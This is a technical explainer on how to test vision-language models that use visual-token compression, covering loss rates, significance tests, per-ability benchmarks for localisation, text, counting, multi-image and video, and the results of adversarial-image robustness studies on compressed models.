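Running the full-token model on every request may take too much compute in regular use. In *Disagree to Prune*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead use a small vision-language model that reads the full image and flags requests where its answer differs from the compressed model's. It flagged most of the losses from each of eight compressors. However, the small model makes its own mistakes, and long answers rarely match word for word, so the method does not rely on the small model when its answer is long or uncertain. The method can find suspicious cases,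 but it cannot replace the full-token run in a formal test.

### Altered inputs and a medical model

Sun and colleagues also altered the inputs to resemble everyday disturbances. Counting each strength separately, they applied 96 image alterations, such as noise, blur and fog, and 87 text alterations, such as typos and missing words. Each compressor received the same altered questions from VQAv2 and GQA.

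The alterations usually increased the share of answers that changed, but altering the text often reduced the share of items that broke. This reduction does not mean that compression became safer, because altered text could also leave fewer right answers to lose. On GQA, it lowered the full-token accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 from 61.9% to about 41%. Dividing the number of broken items by the number of right answers with full tokens removes this effect. The table shows the result for LLaVA-1.5, calculated from the study's figures.

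| Share of right answers lost | Original input | Altered image | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, FastV | 2.8% | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| VQAv2, PyramidDrop | 3.0% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| VQAv2, SparseVLM | 4.3% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| VQAv2, VisionZip | 4.7% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| GQA, FastV | 7.1% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| GQA, PyramidDrop | 7.6% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| GQA, SparseVLM | 9.4% | 10.3% | 9.3% |
| GQA, VisionZip | 9.9% | 9.9% | 10.5% |

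Altering the image raised the loss rate in seven of the eight cases, typically by about one percentage point. Altering the text raised it for all four compressors on VQAv2 but had no consistent effect on GQA. Ordinary disturbances made compression somewhat more harmful in this test, but this effect was much smaller than their direct harm to the model itself.

The table omits HiRED because its results on altered inputs appear to contain an error. Its accuracy on GQA is 61.226% with both the original questions and the altered text, while the other compressors' accuracy fell to about 40% with the altered text. On LLaVA-NeXT, its VQAv2 accuracy is identical in all three conditions. The study's most dramatic figures, which show HiRED changing 47% and 56% of the answers, come from these results and are not reliable.

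Sun and colleagues applied VisionZip, PyramidDrop and a quantisation method, LLM.int8(), to LLaVA-Med, a model for biomedical images. VisionZip changed the overall score on a set of medical conversations only from 60.10 to 60.29. They then used VQA-RAD, a set of 2,248 questions about radiology images.

| Method | Yes-or-no accuracy | Open-question recall | Answers changed | Items broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
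| None | 59.35% | 30.29% | | |
| VisionZip | 58.66% | 30.89% | 29.85% | 5.12% |
| PyramidDrop | 58.81% | 30.38% | 26.20% | 4.54% |
| LLM.int8() | 58.20% | 31.24% | 25.80% | 4.80% |

With VisionZip, about 115 questions went from right to wrong while both average scores moved by less than a point. LLM.int8() changed only about 5% of answers on the general benchmarks, so much of the 26% that changed here may be rewording in longer replies. Guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, and the uncompressed LLaVA-Med scored only 59%, so some of the correct answers it lost were probably lucky guesses. The test shows that compression can make correct answers wrong in a medical setting even when averages are stable, but it gives little idea of how often compression would harm a diagnosis made with a competent model.

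### When a gain is a real improvement

Gains can hide much of the damage. In the PAA-Bench study, Li and colleagues found that gains offset about half to two-thirds of the losses on LLaVA-1.5, depending on the compressor. On Qwen3-VL-8B with a fifth of the tokens kept, gains of 7.76% offset almost all of the losses of 8.85%.

Some gains occur because compression removes misleading tokens. In one of the study's examples, the full-token model misread a stop sign, and the compressed model, without those tokens, correctly answered "4-way". Other gains occur because the model has less of the image to use and gives the answer that is usually true. If most bananas in its training data were yellow, a model that has lost the tokens showing the banana will answer "yellow" and will usually be right.

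To find out how common this second kind is, Li and colleagues looked for "stable corrections", questions that the model answered wrongly with all its visual tokens but correctly in all five trials of random token removal. They then asked the same questions without the image. With 196 tokens kept, the model also answered about 45% of the stable corrections correctly from the text alone. With 16 tokens kept, there were more stable corrections overall, and the model answered 76% of them correctly from the text alone.

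The rise suggests that more of the gains come from guessing from the text as the token budget shrinks. The percentages themselves are less informative because two of the three benchmarks, POPE and MMBench, use yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions respectively, so a model without the image would get many answers right by chance. Li and colleagues also note that the overlap doesn't show what caused any particular correction, and that withholding an image differs from deleting tokens after the model has started to process them.

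A tester can examine a gain by asking the question again without the image and on slightly altered copies of it.

| Result of the checks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Right without the image | The model is using the text or general knowledge, and will fail when the image shows something unusual |
| Wrong without the image, and unstable on altered copies | Chance |
| Wrong without the image, and right on nearly all altered copies | A real improvement, perhaps because compression removed a distraction |

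Correctness preservation leaves out all gains, even real ones, so it measures what the model has lost well but its overall quality poorly. Kübler and colleagues argue for judging a compressed model by its net accuracy, because flips also happen without compression. In their results, two 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1 8B had similar flip rates, 8.7% and 9.0%, but the first showed no loss of accuracy and the second showed a clear one. This is a good reason not to reject a model for its flips alone. But net accuracy is the wrong measure for an operator who has promised that certain documents or diagnoses will keep working, because gains elsewhere don't help those cases.

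The choice of measure can change which compressor looks best. On LLaVA-1.5 with 64 tokens, CDPruner had a relative accuracy of 96.9% and SparseVLM had 88.1%, but SparseVLM preserved 93.3% of the right answers and CDPruner only 89.3%. Li and colleagues attribute such reversals to gains, but gains cannot fully explain this one. When both measures use the same right-or-wrong scores, relative accuracy equals preservation plus gains, so it cannot be lower than preservation, yet SparseVLM's is about 5 points lower. The study calculated relative accuracy from each benchmark's original scoring method and preservation from right-or-wrong scores, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A tester can avoid this problem by calculating both from the same table of right and wrong answers.

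### Testing the net difference

McNemar's test checks whether the difference between the number of losses and the number of gains is larger than chance would explain. It uses only the items whose score changed, because items that both models get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference. If compression had no overall effect on accuracy, each changed item would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain.

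In the worked case, 50 of the 92 changed items are losses. The chance of at least 50 heads in 92 tosses is about 23%, so the result gives no clear evidence that accuracy has fallen. McNemar's original formula leads to the same conclusion:

(L − G)² / (L + G) = 8² / 92 ≈ 0.70

The usual threshold for a significant difference is 3.84.

The same proportions would be conclusive with more items. The second of the two 8-bit Llama models lost 0.79 points of accuracy and flipped 9.0% of its scores, almost exactly as in the worked case. Kübler and colleagues had 25,282 questions instead of 1,000, and the chance of a drop that large without a real effect was about 1 in 60,000. The worked case is inconclusive because the test is small, so the tester can't treat it as evidence that compression is harmless.

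A confidence interval makes the uncertainty visible. The standard error of the accuracy difference is

√(L + G − (L − G)²/N) / N ≈ 0.96 percentage points

which gives a 95% interval from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 1.1. To show that two models are equivalent, as Singh explains, the tester has to choose a margin in advance and show that the difference lies within it. For a margin of 2 points, the usual method requires the 90% interval to fall entirely between −2 and +2. Here it runs from −2.4 to +0.8, so the test doesn't establish equivalence either.

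Singh also gives a formula for the number of items needed. If 9.2% of items change and the true difference is zero, the formula gives about 1,420 items for a margin of 2 points. Singh aims for an 80% chance of success, but 1,420 items give only about 60%, because the interval can cross the margin on either side. An 80% chance requires about 1,970 items.

Pooling several benchmarks makes the test more sensitive to a general decline but can hide a decline on one of them. For another 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B, Kübler and colleagues found no significant drop when they pooled six benchmarks (p = 0.21). They did find one when they based the test on the benchmark with the clearest drop, after correcting for having picked it from the six (p = 0.014).

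### An interval for the losses themselves

McNemar's test cannot show that nothing broke, however large the sample, because it only compares the number of answers that broke with the number that were fixed. In the most extreme of Singh's comparisons, quantisation broke 34 of 198 answers and fixed another 34. The test correctly showed no sign of a net difference (p = 1.0), although about a third of the items had changed.

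The tester therefore needs a separate estimate of the loss rate. In the worked case it is p = 50/700 = 7.1%. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where n is the number of right answers before compression and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With n = 700, the interval runs from about 5.5% to 9.3%. So although it is unclear whether overall accuracy fell, it is clear that the model lost a substantial share of its right answers on this kind of item.

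The number of gains does not affect this calculation. If compression had fixed 60 answers instead of 42, accuracy would have risen by a point, but the interval for losses would be the same. Even with 0 losses among 700 right answers, a loss rate of up to about 0.5% would still be plausible.

The formula treats the items as independent. This makes the interval too narrow if the test has several questions about each image, as POPE does, because one badly chosen set of tokens can cause several wrong answers. In that case the tester can repeatedly sample images with replacement, keeping all of each image's questions together, recalculate the loss rate each time, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

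The interval also includes losses that would have happened without compression, so the tester can report the loss rate from the repeated full-token run beside it. The interval applies only to the mix of items in the test, so a test made up of items that Random-Pass@k labels hard will overstate the loss rate for ordinary requests.

For the same reason, one loss rate for the whole test can be misleading. *Disagree to Prune* reports results for InternVL3-38B with IF-Prune, a compressor that learns token importance from a small model. With only 2.5% of the tokens kept, the score fell from 90.8 to 89.5 on POPE and from 88.9 to 52.2 on ChartQA. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of question would give a loss rate far too high for POPE questions and far too low for ChartQA questions. The tester should therefore calculate the rate and its interval separately for each kind of question the system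 has to answer.

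## Testing fine detail, location, video and multiple images

A compressed model can answer general questions about an image almost as well as before and still lose most of its ability to locate objects. LLaVA-1.5 with VisionZip and 64 visual tokens keeps about 94% of its general performance, but Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Nüwa* that it keeps only 7% of its performance on benchmarks for locating objects. General questions are a poor test of locating objects, reading small text and charts, counting, comparing images and finding brief events in videos, so a tester needs separate items for each ability the application depends on.

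### Locating an object

The most common benchmarks for locating objects are RefCOCO and its variants. Each item describes an object in a photograph, such as "the man in the red hat", and the model replies with the coordinates of a box around it. The answer usually counts as right if the box has an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with the correct box. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

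In *Feather the Throttle*, Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024) used FastV to drop 75% of the visual tokens after the third layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model.

| Ability | Benchmark | Share of full-token score lost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a statement about spatial relations | VSR | 0.1% |
| Counting | TallyQA | 3.7% |
| Saying whether an object is present | POPE | 4.8% |
| Answering general questions | VQAv2 | 7.9% |
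| Reading text in photographs | TextVQA | 42.0% |
| Locating objects in clutter | OCID-Ref | 86.0% |
| Locating objects in photographs | RefCOCO | 88.9% |

Dropping only half the tokens cut the localisation score by 45%. With or without compression, the model scored only about 63% on VSR, which also appears to test location. Guessing gives 50%, so the VSR score had little room to fall.

FastV kept mostly patches near the bottom of the image, because of the positional bias described earlier. To find out why this did not lower the other scores much, Endo and colleagues reran the model with the dropped tokens removed from the start, so that those tokens could not pass on information first. The scores hardly changed, so a poor selection of patches was enough to answer most of these questions.

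Compression can remove the patches that show an object's edges and can also distort the layout of the patches that remain. VisionZip numbers the tokens it keeps consecutively, so the language model no longer receives their original spacing. When Huang and colleagues spread these numbers over the original range, the RefCOCO score with 128 tokens rose from 4.5% to 21.4%, while GQA accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. FastV, which keeps the original position numbers, gained only 3.1 points from the same change.

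Huang and colleagues conclude that the loss of positions is the main cause of the failures. However, the repair recovered only 17 of the 54 points that VisionZip had lost from the full-token score of 58.3%. Missing evidence probably accounts for much of the rest.

In a further experiment, the researchers kept all the visual tokens but stopped the last token of the sequence, from which the model predicts its next word, from attending to them in layers 8 to 15. GQA accuracy stayed at about 62%, but the RefCOCO score fell to 2%. The text tokens had apparently already gathered enough from the image to answer general questions, but the model still needed direct access to the visual tokens in those layers to produce coordinates.

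A good test item includes a second object of the same kind, so that recognising the category is not enough to find the target. Targets should vary in size and appear in every part of the image, including the top. Recording the IoU as well as pass or fail lets the tester see boxes getting worse before they fail. A box whose IoU drops from 0.90 to 0.55 still passes, but it may be too inaccurate for software that has to click a small button.

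### Reading small text and charts

Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Matters*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B on text in photographs, charts and infographics (InfoVQA). These are the model's scores with VisPruner on those tests and on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge.

| Benchmark | All tokens | 70% removed | 80% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 51.7 | 51.6 | 50.2 | 48.3 |
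| TextVQA | 83.0 | 75.9 | 67.9 | 45.5 |
| ChartQA | 83.5 | 66.7 | 54.4 | 30.9 |
| InfoVQA | 81.2 | 52.6 | 42.0 | 30.4 |

With 80% of visual tokens removed, the model lost nearly half its InfoVQA score but almost none of its MMMU score, so a tester who used only MMMU would miss the damage.

Text and charts also need separate scores. The compressor ZOO-Prune keeps a varied set of tokens that strongly affect the projector's output. With 80% of visual tokens removed, it beat FastV by 31 points on ChartQA but trailed it by 8 on TextVQA.

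Kang and colleagues show two typical failures. In one, ZOO-Prune kept the most prominent parts of a calculator but dropped the brand name the question asked for. In the other, SparseVLM kept the label "I was the victim" in a graphic but lost its percentage. Merging can do similar damage without dropping a patch completely. Zhu, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Speaks for the Pruned?* that an averaged token can dilute small text, object edges and chart marks.

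*Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* presents UniPruneBench, a benchmark that compares compressors on each ability separately. When DivPrune kept 11.1% of the visual tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 48% of its score on OCRBench, 14% on the general benchmark MMBench and 11% on POPE. InternVL3-8B lost 19% on a benchmark of text-rich images and 1.5% on POPE.

The paper concludes that reading text is the most vulnerable ability, but two of its results show larger losses and need a closer look:

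- **Mathematics:** Qwen2.5-VL lost about 61% of its score on the MATH-Vision benchmark with a third of the tokens and 63% with a ninth. Since the loss hardly depends on the budget, missing detail may not be the main cause.
- **Chinese questions:** With DivPrune and 64 tokens, LLaVA-1.5 fell from 43.5% to 6.1% on the Chinese version of MMBench but lost only 9% of its score on the English version. Zhu and colleagues report 52.3% for the same model, compressor and budget, so the collapse may come from how the test was run or scored.

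When one group of items collapses like this, the tester should read the replies before blaming the missing tokens.

The prompt can also hide losses. Endo and colleagues note that earlier studies of TextVQA found much smaller losses because their prompts included text that separate software had read from the image. Test prompts should include such text only if the deployed system supplies it.

A good text item has an answer that appears once and cannot be guessed, such as a serial number. A set of these items is better with several print sizes, down to the smallest that the full-token model reads reliably. A good chart item depends on a label, a mark and an axis that are far apart, because a compressor can keep two of them and lose the third.

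### Counting

The small loss on TallyQA does not show that compression leaves counting ability intact. A model can often guess a low count from the kind of scene, and Endo and colleagues found that patches mostly from the bottom of the image were enough to answer most of the questions.

Counting may be especially difficult for compressors that remove redundancy. Eight identical bottles on a shelf produce similar visual tokens, so DivPrune may keep only some of them, and a merging compressor may average several into one. The model could then still detect bottles but would lack the information needed to count them.

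To check this, the tester can photograph or generate the same scene with five, six, seven and eight identical objects spread across the whole image. Recording the size and direction of each error will show whether the compressed model tends to undercount. It also helps to include different objects that are easy to tell apart. If the model can count those but not the identical ones, the compressor is probably discarding repeats.

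### Comparing several images

When several images share one token budget, a compressor can leave too few tokens for the image needed to answer the question. It can also remove the one small region where two images differ.

In *Multi-Image Visual Token Pruning in Large Visual Language Models*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on five benchmarks, including MIRB and MuirBench, which averages 4.3 images per item. They propose a compressor, AVTP, that gives an image a larger share of tokens if its tokens change more, on average, as they pass through the language model.

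| Model and benchmark | No compression | DivPrune | AVTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, MuirBench | 52.3% | 43.5% | 50.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MIRB | 45.5% | 34.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MuirBench | 64.8% | 64.0% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MIRB | 45.2% | 40.8% | 41.9% |

AVTP recovered most of InternVL3.5's loss on MuirBench but less than half of its loss on MIRB. Compression with AVTP raised LLaVA-OneVision's MuirBench score from 31.9% to 36.5%. AVTP's rule could still fail on a mostly blank image with one crucial detail, because the blank patches would lower the image's average and therefore its share of the tokens.

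The study also shows how crashes can look like wrong answers. On MuirBench, InternVL3.5 scored 30.2% with FastV and 18.5% with VisionZip, compared with 52.3% without compression. But it ran out of memory on 1,070 of the 2,600 items with FastV and 1,632 with VisionZip. If the scores count these crashes as wrong answers, the model correctly answered about 51% of the items it finished with FastV and 50% with VisionZip. Comparing these figures with the uncompressed score isn't fair either, because the items it didn't finish probably had the most visual tokens. A tester should count crashes separately and compare answers only on items that both versions completed.

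A good multi-image question requires information from more than one image. For example, the tester can show two photographs of a shelf and ask which product someone moved. Repeating the question with the images in a different order will show whether the compressor favours the first or last one. Adding irrelevant images will show whether they take tokens away from the relevant ones.

### Finding a brief event in a video

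Many questions about videos can be answered from one informative frame, so they are a weak test of whether a model can follow events over time. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B with VisionZip on three video question benchmarks. With a quarter of the tokens, the average score fell from 51.8 to 47.9, so the model kept 93% of its performance.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping the Evidence Chain*, used the same model, compressor and share of tokens to test whether the model could give the start and end times of a described event. The model kept 77% of its performance on the Charades-STA benchmark and 58% on ActivityNet-Grounding. This study and the previous one used different videos and frame settings, so comparing their results gives only a rough idea of how much harder it is to locate events in time under compression.

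The score for event times is also an IoU, but it uses seconds instead of areas. If an event runs from second 20 to second 30 and the model answers 24 to 34, the two periods share 6 seconds and together cover 14, so the IoU is 0.43. This answer passes at a threshold of 0.3 but fails at 0.5.

The choice of threshold affects how serious the damage looks. SemVID, a compressor Li and colleagues designed for this task, lowered the average IoU on Charades-STA by 11% when it kept 12.5% of the tokens. But the share of answers with an IoU of at least 0.7 fell by a quarter, from 40.8% to 30.7%. Tests for applications that need exact times should therefore use the stricter threshold.

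Compressors can lose the frames around the start and end of an event. Li and colleagues suggest that VisionZip does this by merging moments that look alike, and FastVID by spending most of its tokens on a few frames. On Charades-STA, with 12.5% of the tokens, random removal kept 74% of the original performance, compared with 66% for VisionZip and 64% for FastVID.

A compressor can also keep choosing the same uninformative tokens. *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (2026) tested HoliTom, a video compressor that removes redundancy over time and within frames, with its temporal part switched off. The compressor then selected a small group of tokens far more often than the rest, and the model made more false statements about events.

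Lowering the resolution of every frame may work better than removing tokens. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* found this at budgets of 25% and 50%, and suggests that a complete but coarser view preserves the order of events better than sharp fragments do. Plain downsampling is therefore a particularly useful control for video.

A good video question asks about an event that happens once, lasts a few seconds and leaves no trace in later frames. The tester also has to check that the event appears in the frames the system samples. A system that spreads 128 frames over a ten-minute video takes one every 4.7 seconds, so it will miss more than half of all two-second events before compression begins. Subtitles can give away the answer, so *QCPruner* (2026) leaves them out when testing on the Video-MME benchmark.

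### How much better selection recovers

Compressors can avoid much of this damage by spreading tokens across the image or video, preserving their positions, or using the question to guide compression at a suitable layer. The table gives the share of full-token performance that remained with an ordinary compressor and with one designed to protect the ability being tested.

| Task | Model and tokens kept | Ordinary compressor | Protective compressor |
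|---|---|---|---|
| Locating objects | LLaVA-1.5, 22% | VisionZip: 8% | Nüwa: 75% |
| Locating objects | LLaVA-1.5, 11% | VisionZip: 7% | Nüwa: 47% |
| TextVQA | Qwen3-VL-8B, 20% | VisPruner: 82% | Kang and colleagues: 97% |
| ChartQA | Qwen3-VL-8B, 20% | VisPruner: 65% | Kang and colleagues: 90% |
| InfoVQA | Qwen3-VL-8B, 20% | VisPruner: 52% | Kang and colleagues: 80% |
| Event times, Charades-STA | Qwen3-VL-4B, 12.5% | VisionZip: 66% | SemVID: 89% |
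| Event times, ActivityNet-Grounding | Qwen3-VL-4B, 12.5% | VisionZip: 49% | SemVID: 95% |

Nüwa divides the image into a grid of regions and keeps the most important tokens from each. When Huang and colleagues left out this step at a budget of 128 tokens, the RefCOCO score fell from 45.1% to 6.4%, but GQA accuracy fell only from 60.2% to 59.6%. A developer who tested only on GQA would have seen little reason to include the step.

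Endo and colleagues' compressor, FEATHER, also keeps tokens from across the image. It scores tokens without regard to position, adds some sampled at regular intervals across the image, and removes tokens a second time, more heavily, halfway through the language model. FEATHER lost 26% of localisation performance, compared with nearly 90% for FastV at a similar reduction in computation.

SemVID reserves a few tokens for every frame and gives more to frames that match the question or show a change. With only this allocation method added, FastVID kept 87% of full-token performance on Charades-STA, up from 64%.

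Kang and colleagues' compressor first selects tokens by attention in the vision encoder but keeps some extra ones until halfway through the language model. It then makes the final selection using attention from the text, which they found identifies relevant regions much better in the middle layers than in the early ones.

Their comparison somewhat favors their own method. At "80% removal", their method keeps 36% of the tokens for the first half of the layers and 20% for the second, an average of 28%, while VisPruner keeps only 20% throughout. At "90% removal", their method keeps an average of 19%, so it is fairer to compare that setting with VisPruner at 80%. Their method still scores higher, with 69.1 to VisPruner's 54.4 on ChartQA and 56.8 to 42.0 on InfoVQA, so the extra tokens do not explain most of the advantage.

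Infographics remain difficult, and even this method lost 20% of the InfoVQA score when it removed 80% of the tokens and 30% when it removed 90%. The remaining loss in locating objects depends heavily on the model and on how many tokens are kept. With Nüwa, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 84% of its performance with a quarter of the tokens, but LLaVA-NeXT kept only 22% with 5.6% of them. When Li and colleagues tested SemVID on finding when events happen in a video, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept only 64% of its performance on Charades-STA. They suggest that Qwen3-VL does better because it receives a written timestamp before each frame, though they did not test this explanation separately.

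A single recommended budget can therefore be misleading. *How Many Visual Tokens Do Multimodal Language Models Need?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a compressor that uses the question and reserves tokens for neglected parts of the image. On Qwen3-VL models, it needed an average of 39.9% of the tokens to keep 97% of full-token performance, compared with 50.1% for its best competitor. But none of the paper's eleven benchmarks is dedicated to documents, charts or drawing boxes around objects, so 40% may be too few for those tasks.

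### A test set for reading invoices

If a company uses a model with visual-token compression to read scanned invoices and highlight each value for a clerk to check, its test set can leave out video and ordinary photographs, but it needs several kinds of questions about invoices.

| Item type | Example | Why to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Unique string | The bank account number | The model cannot work out a missing digit from the rest of the page |
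| One of several similar values | The amount before tax | The compressor may keep the label but lose its value |
| Table lookup | The unit price of the third product | The model needs the row, the column heading and the cell |
| Count | The number of products listed | The compressor may discard rows that look alike |
| Location | A box around the total | The model may read the value correctly but highlight the wrong place |
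| Several pages | Which of two invoices charges more for the same part | One page may receive too few tokens |
| Chart | The month with the highest use on an energy bill | The model has to connect a bar with its label |

The total alone would be a weak test, because a model that cannot read it may still get it right by adding the tax to the net amount. A bank account number is a better test because it can't be calculated from other figures. Any wrong digit should count as an error, but a missing comma in "4,012.46" should not.

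The same fields should appear in different parts of the page and in different print sizes across the invoices. Some invoices should be wide enough for the system to add padding. Asking about every field on each page also helps. If the compressor ignores the question and the model answers only some of a page's questions correctly, the wrong answers show which fields the kept tokens fail to cover.

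Each item type needs enough examples to estimate its own loss rate. If the full-token model answers 50 account-number questions correctly and the compressed model also gets them all right, the 95% Wilson interval for the loss rate extends up to 7.1%. With 200 correct answers and no losses, the upper limit falls to 1.9%. These figures assume that each question uses a different invoice.

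## Testing with noisy and adversarial images

Ordinary test items can be used to estimate how often compression breaks an answer on the images a system normally receives, but they give little idea of what happens when someone alters an image to cause a failure. These altered images, called adversarial images, differ from the originals by small, deliberately chosen changes, often too slight for a person to notice. Four studies from 2026 used them to test compressed models. In one, about a fifth of the answers that had been right both with and without compression became wrong on the adversarial images only when compression was on.

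### What a worst-case test adds

A random-noise test makes a few arbitrary changes to an image, while an adversarial test searches for a harmful change. Zhang and colleagues used both in their security study, with the same limit on how much any colour value could change. Compression added only 2.36 percentage points to the share of clean performance lost to random noise, but 47.61 points to the share lost to adversarial changes. A tester who used only noise would have concluded that compression hardly affected these models' robustness.

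A failure rate of 20% on adversarial images means that someone with the necessary access could make about a fifth of the tested answers fail. This worst-case rate does not predict how often users' images will cause failures. A low rate does not rule out a weakness, because the search may have missed the harmful changes.

### Scoring four runs per item

Each item needs four runs: the clean image and the altered image, each with and without the compressor. From these, Li and colleagues, who also ran the token-exchange experiments, calculate a compression-specific failure rate. They start with the items that the model answers correctly on the clean image both with all tokens and under compression. The rate is the share of these items on which the altered image still gets a right answer with all tokens but a wrong one under compression. If I′ is the altered image,

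compression-specific failure rate = (starting items with f(I′, T) right and f(I′, T; C) wrong) / (items with f(I, T) and f(I, T; C) both right)

Starting with items that the model answers correctly both with and without compression excludes the losses that compression causes on clean images, which the ordinary comparison already counts. The tester should also report the full-token failure rate, which is the share of correct answers that become wrong when the image is altered, even with all tokens kept.

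Yan and colleagues instead use a conditional failure rate, which they call the conditional blinding rate. It divides the same number of failures by a smaller total, which includes only the items the model still answers correctly on the altered image when it uses all tokens. Invented counts for two sets of altered images show how much the choice of denominator matters.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
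| Items right both ways on the clean image | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong with all tokens on the altered image | 50 | 700 |
| Still right with all tokens | 950 | 300 |
| Of these, wrong under compression | 190 | 120 |
| **Compression-specific failure rate** | 19% | 12% |
| **Conditional failure rate** | 20% | 40% |

Set B causes fewer compression-specific failures, yet its conditional rate is twice as high. It has already broken most items with all tokens, so the remaining failures make up a large share of a small group. If F is the share of starting items that fail with all tokens,

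conditional failure rate = compression-specific failure rate / (1 − F)

The two rates are close when F is small and far apart when it is large.

The same reversal appears in real results. Yan and colleagues report a conditional failure rate of 43.1% for images made with a method called CAGE and 22.1% for images made with their own method, FATA. But among 14,316 cases that the full-token model answered correctly on the clean image, it failed before any compression on 64.5% with CAGE and only 5.3% with FATA. Multiplying each conditional rate by the share of cases the model still answered correctly gives roughly 15% for CAGE and 21% for FATA. By this estimate, FATA caused more failures that only compression could explain.

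The conditional rate is still useful to an operator who screens incoming images with the full-token model, because it estimates how often the compressed model fails on images that pass the screening. The compression-specific rate is better for comparing how many failures two sets of images cause.

### Images matched to the token budget

Images made to mislead the full-token model can understate how vulnerable the compressed model is. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on LLaVA with VisionZip in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression*. They altered one set of images to disrupt all 576 visual tokens. In other sets, they concentrated the damage on fewer, top-ranked tokens, and could match the number of targeted tokens to the number the compressor keeps. The table gives the model's accuracy on VQAv2.

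| Tokens kept by the model | Images made against all 576 tokens | Images matched to the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 55.7% | 50.7% |
| 64 | 53.5% | 48.7% |
| 16 | 49.7% | 44.4% |

Testing with the unmatched images would overstate the 16-token model's accuracy under attack by 5.3 points. The model scored 63.2% on clean images and 44.3% with no visual tokens. The matched images therefore removed almost all the accuracy gained from seeing the picture, while the unmatched images left more than a quarter of it.

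Adversarial images made for the wrong token budget can be a weaker attack than images made without accounting for compression. When the model kept 192 tokens, its accuracy was 60.4% on images made for a budget of 16, higher than on images made against all 576. A system that changes its budget under load therefore needs to be tested with images made for each budget.

The researchers used this experiment to develop CAGE, which does not require the exact budget. It concentrates the damage on tokens that are likely to survive over a range of budgets, and is designed to keep the damaged tokens highly ranked. They compared it with VEAttack, an earlier method that disturbs all the tokens. These accuracies are averages over five compressors that each kept 64 tokens.

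| Benchmark | Clean images | VEAttack | CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 52.6% | 40.2% | 34.9% |
| TextVQA | 53.4% | 31.1% | 18.9% |
| VQAv2 | 69.8% | 54.0% | 45.0% |

The difference was largest on TextVQA, where the answer often depends on a few patches containing text. It was smaller on Qwen2.5-VL. When the model kept all its tokens, its VQAv2 accuracy was 40.3% under VEAttack and 40.2% under CAGE. With a quarter of the tokens, the average difference was still only 1.2 points. The researchers suggest that VEAttack already suits Qwen's encoder, which merges tokens by design.

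CAGE's images also mislead the full-token model, so they do not isolate failures caused by compression. On VQAv2, they lowered LLaVA's full-token accuracy from 74.5% to 49.4%. The ICML 2026 version of the paper concludes that robustness tests that ignore compression can be too optimistic. The experiments support that conclusion, but they do not show how many answers would have been right with the compressor off.

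To separate the effect of the attack from the ordinary effect of losing tokens, Zhang and colleagues also divided accuracy on altered images by accuracy on clean ones. With VEAttack, this ratio rose from 75% with all tokens to 82% with 16, but much of the rise comes from questions that the model can answer without the image. The model scores 44.3% with no visual tokens. Subtracting that score from both accuracies gives a ratio of 38% with all tokens and 35% with 16, so compression no longer appears to make the model more robust. With CAGE, the corrected ratio falls from 17% with all tokens to 3% with 64. Testers who report this ratio should therefore also measure accuracy without an image.

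### Failures that appear only under compression

In their September 2026 study, Li and colleagues designed CIRA to alter images without changing the answers a model gives when it keeps all its visual tokens. The alterations overturn the vision encoder's ranking of the patches but preserve the content of those that drop out of the top ranks. The researchers made one altered version of each image without using the question, the compressor or the exact token budget, and reused it in every test.

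The main test used LLaVA-1.5 and 1,000 randomly chosen questions from each of POPE, TextVQA and MME. The compression-specific failure rate averaged 20.35% over the three benchmarks, and the full-token failure rate was 6.92%.

| Compressor | 192 tokens | 128 tokens | 64 tokens | 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionZip | 8.8% | 14.2% | 23.0% | 26.9% |
| VisPruner | 7.8% | 11.2% | 17.7% | 23.2% |
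| PruMerge | 24.1% | 29.6% | 35.5% | 38.7% |
| FastV | 7.5% | 10.9% | 20.4% | 26.3% |
| **Average** | 12.04% | 16.5% | 24.1% | 28.78% |

The rate more than doubled as the token budget fell from 192 to 32. PruMerge was by far the most vulnerable, with a rate of 48.7% on TextVQA at 32 tokens. VisPruner had the lowest average, perhaps because it chooses only half of its tokens by rank. The researchers made the images without using FastV's language-model scores, but this gave FastV little protection at small budgets.

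When the researchers made images for VisionZip without trying to change the token ranking, the compression-specific failure rate fell from 18.22% to 3.68%. The change in ranking therefore caused most of these failures. When they instead stopped preserving the displaced tokens, the compression-specific failure rate stayed near 17%, but the full-token failure rate rose from 6.92% to 23.10%.

The results were less clear on two newer models, for which Li and colleagues made separate images. These rates are averages over the four compressors and three budgets.

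| Model and benchmark | Compression-specific failures | Full-token failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, TextVQA | 37.9% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | 8.5% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MME | 8.1% | 12.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, TextVQA | 23.7% | 12.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, POPE | 6.3% | 11.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MME | 7.5% | 5.8% |

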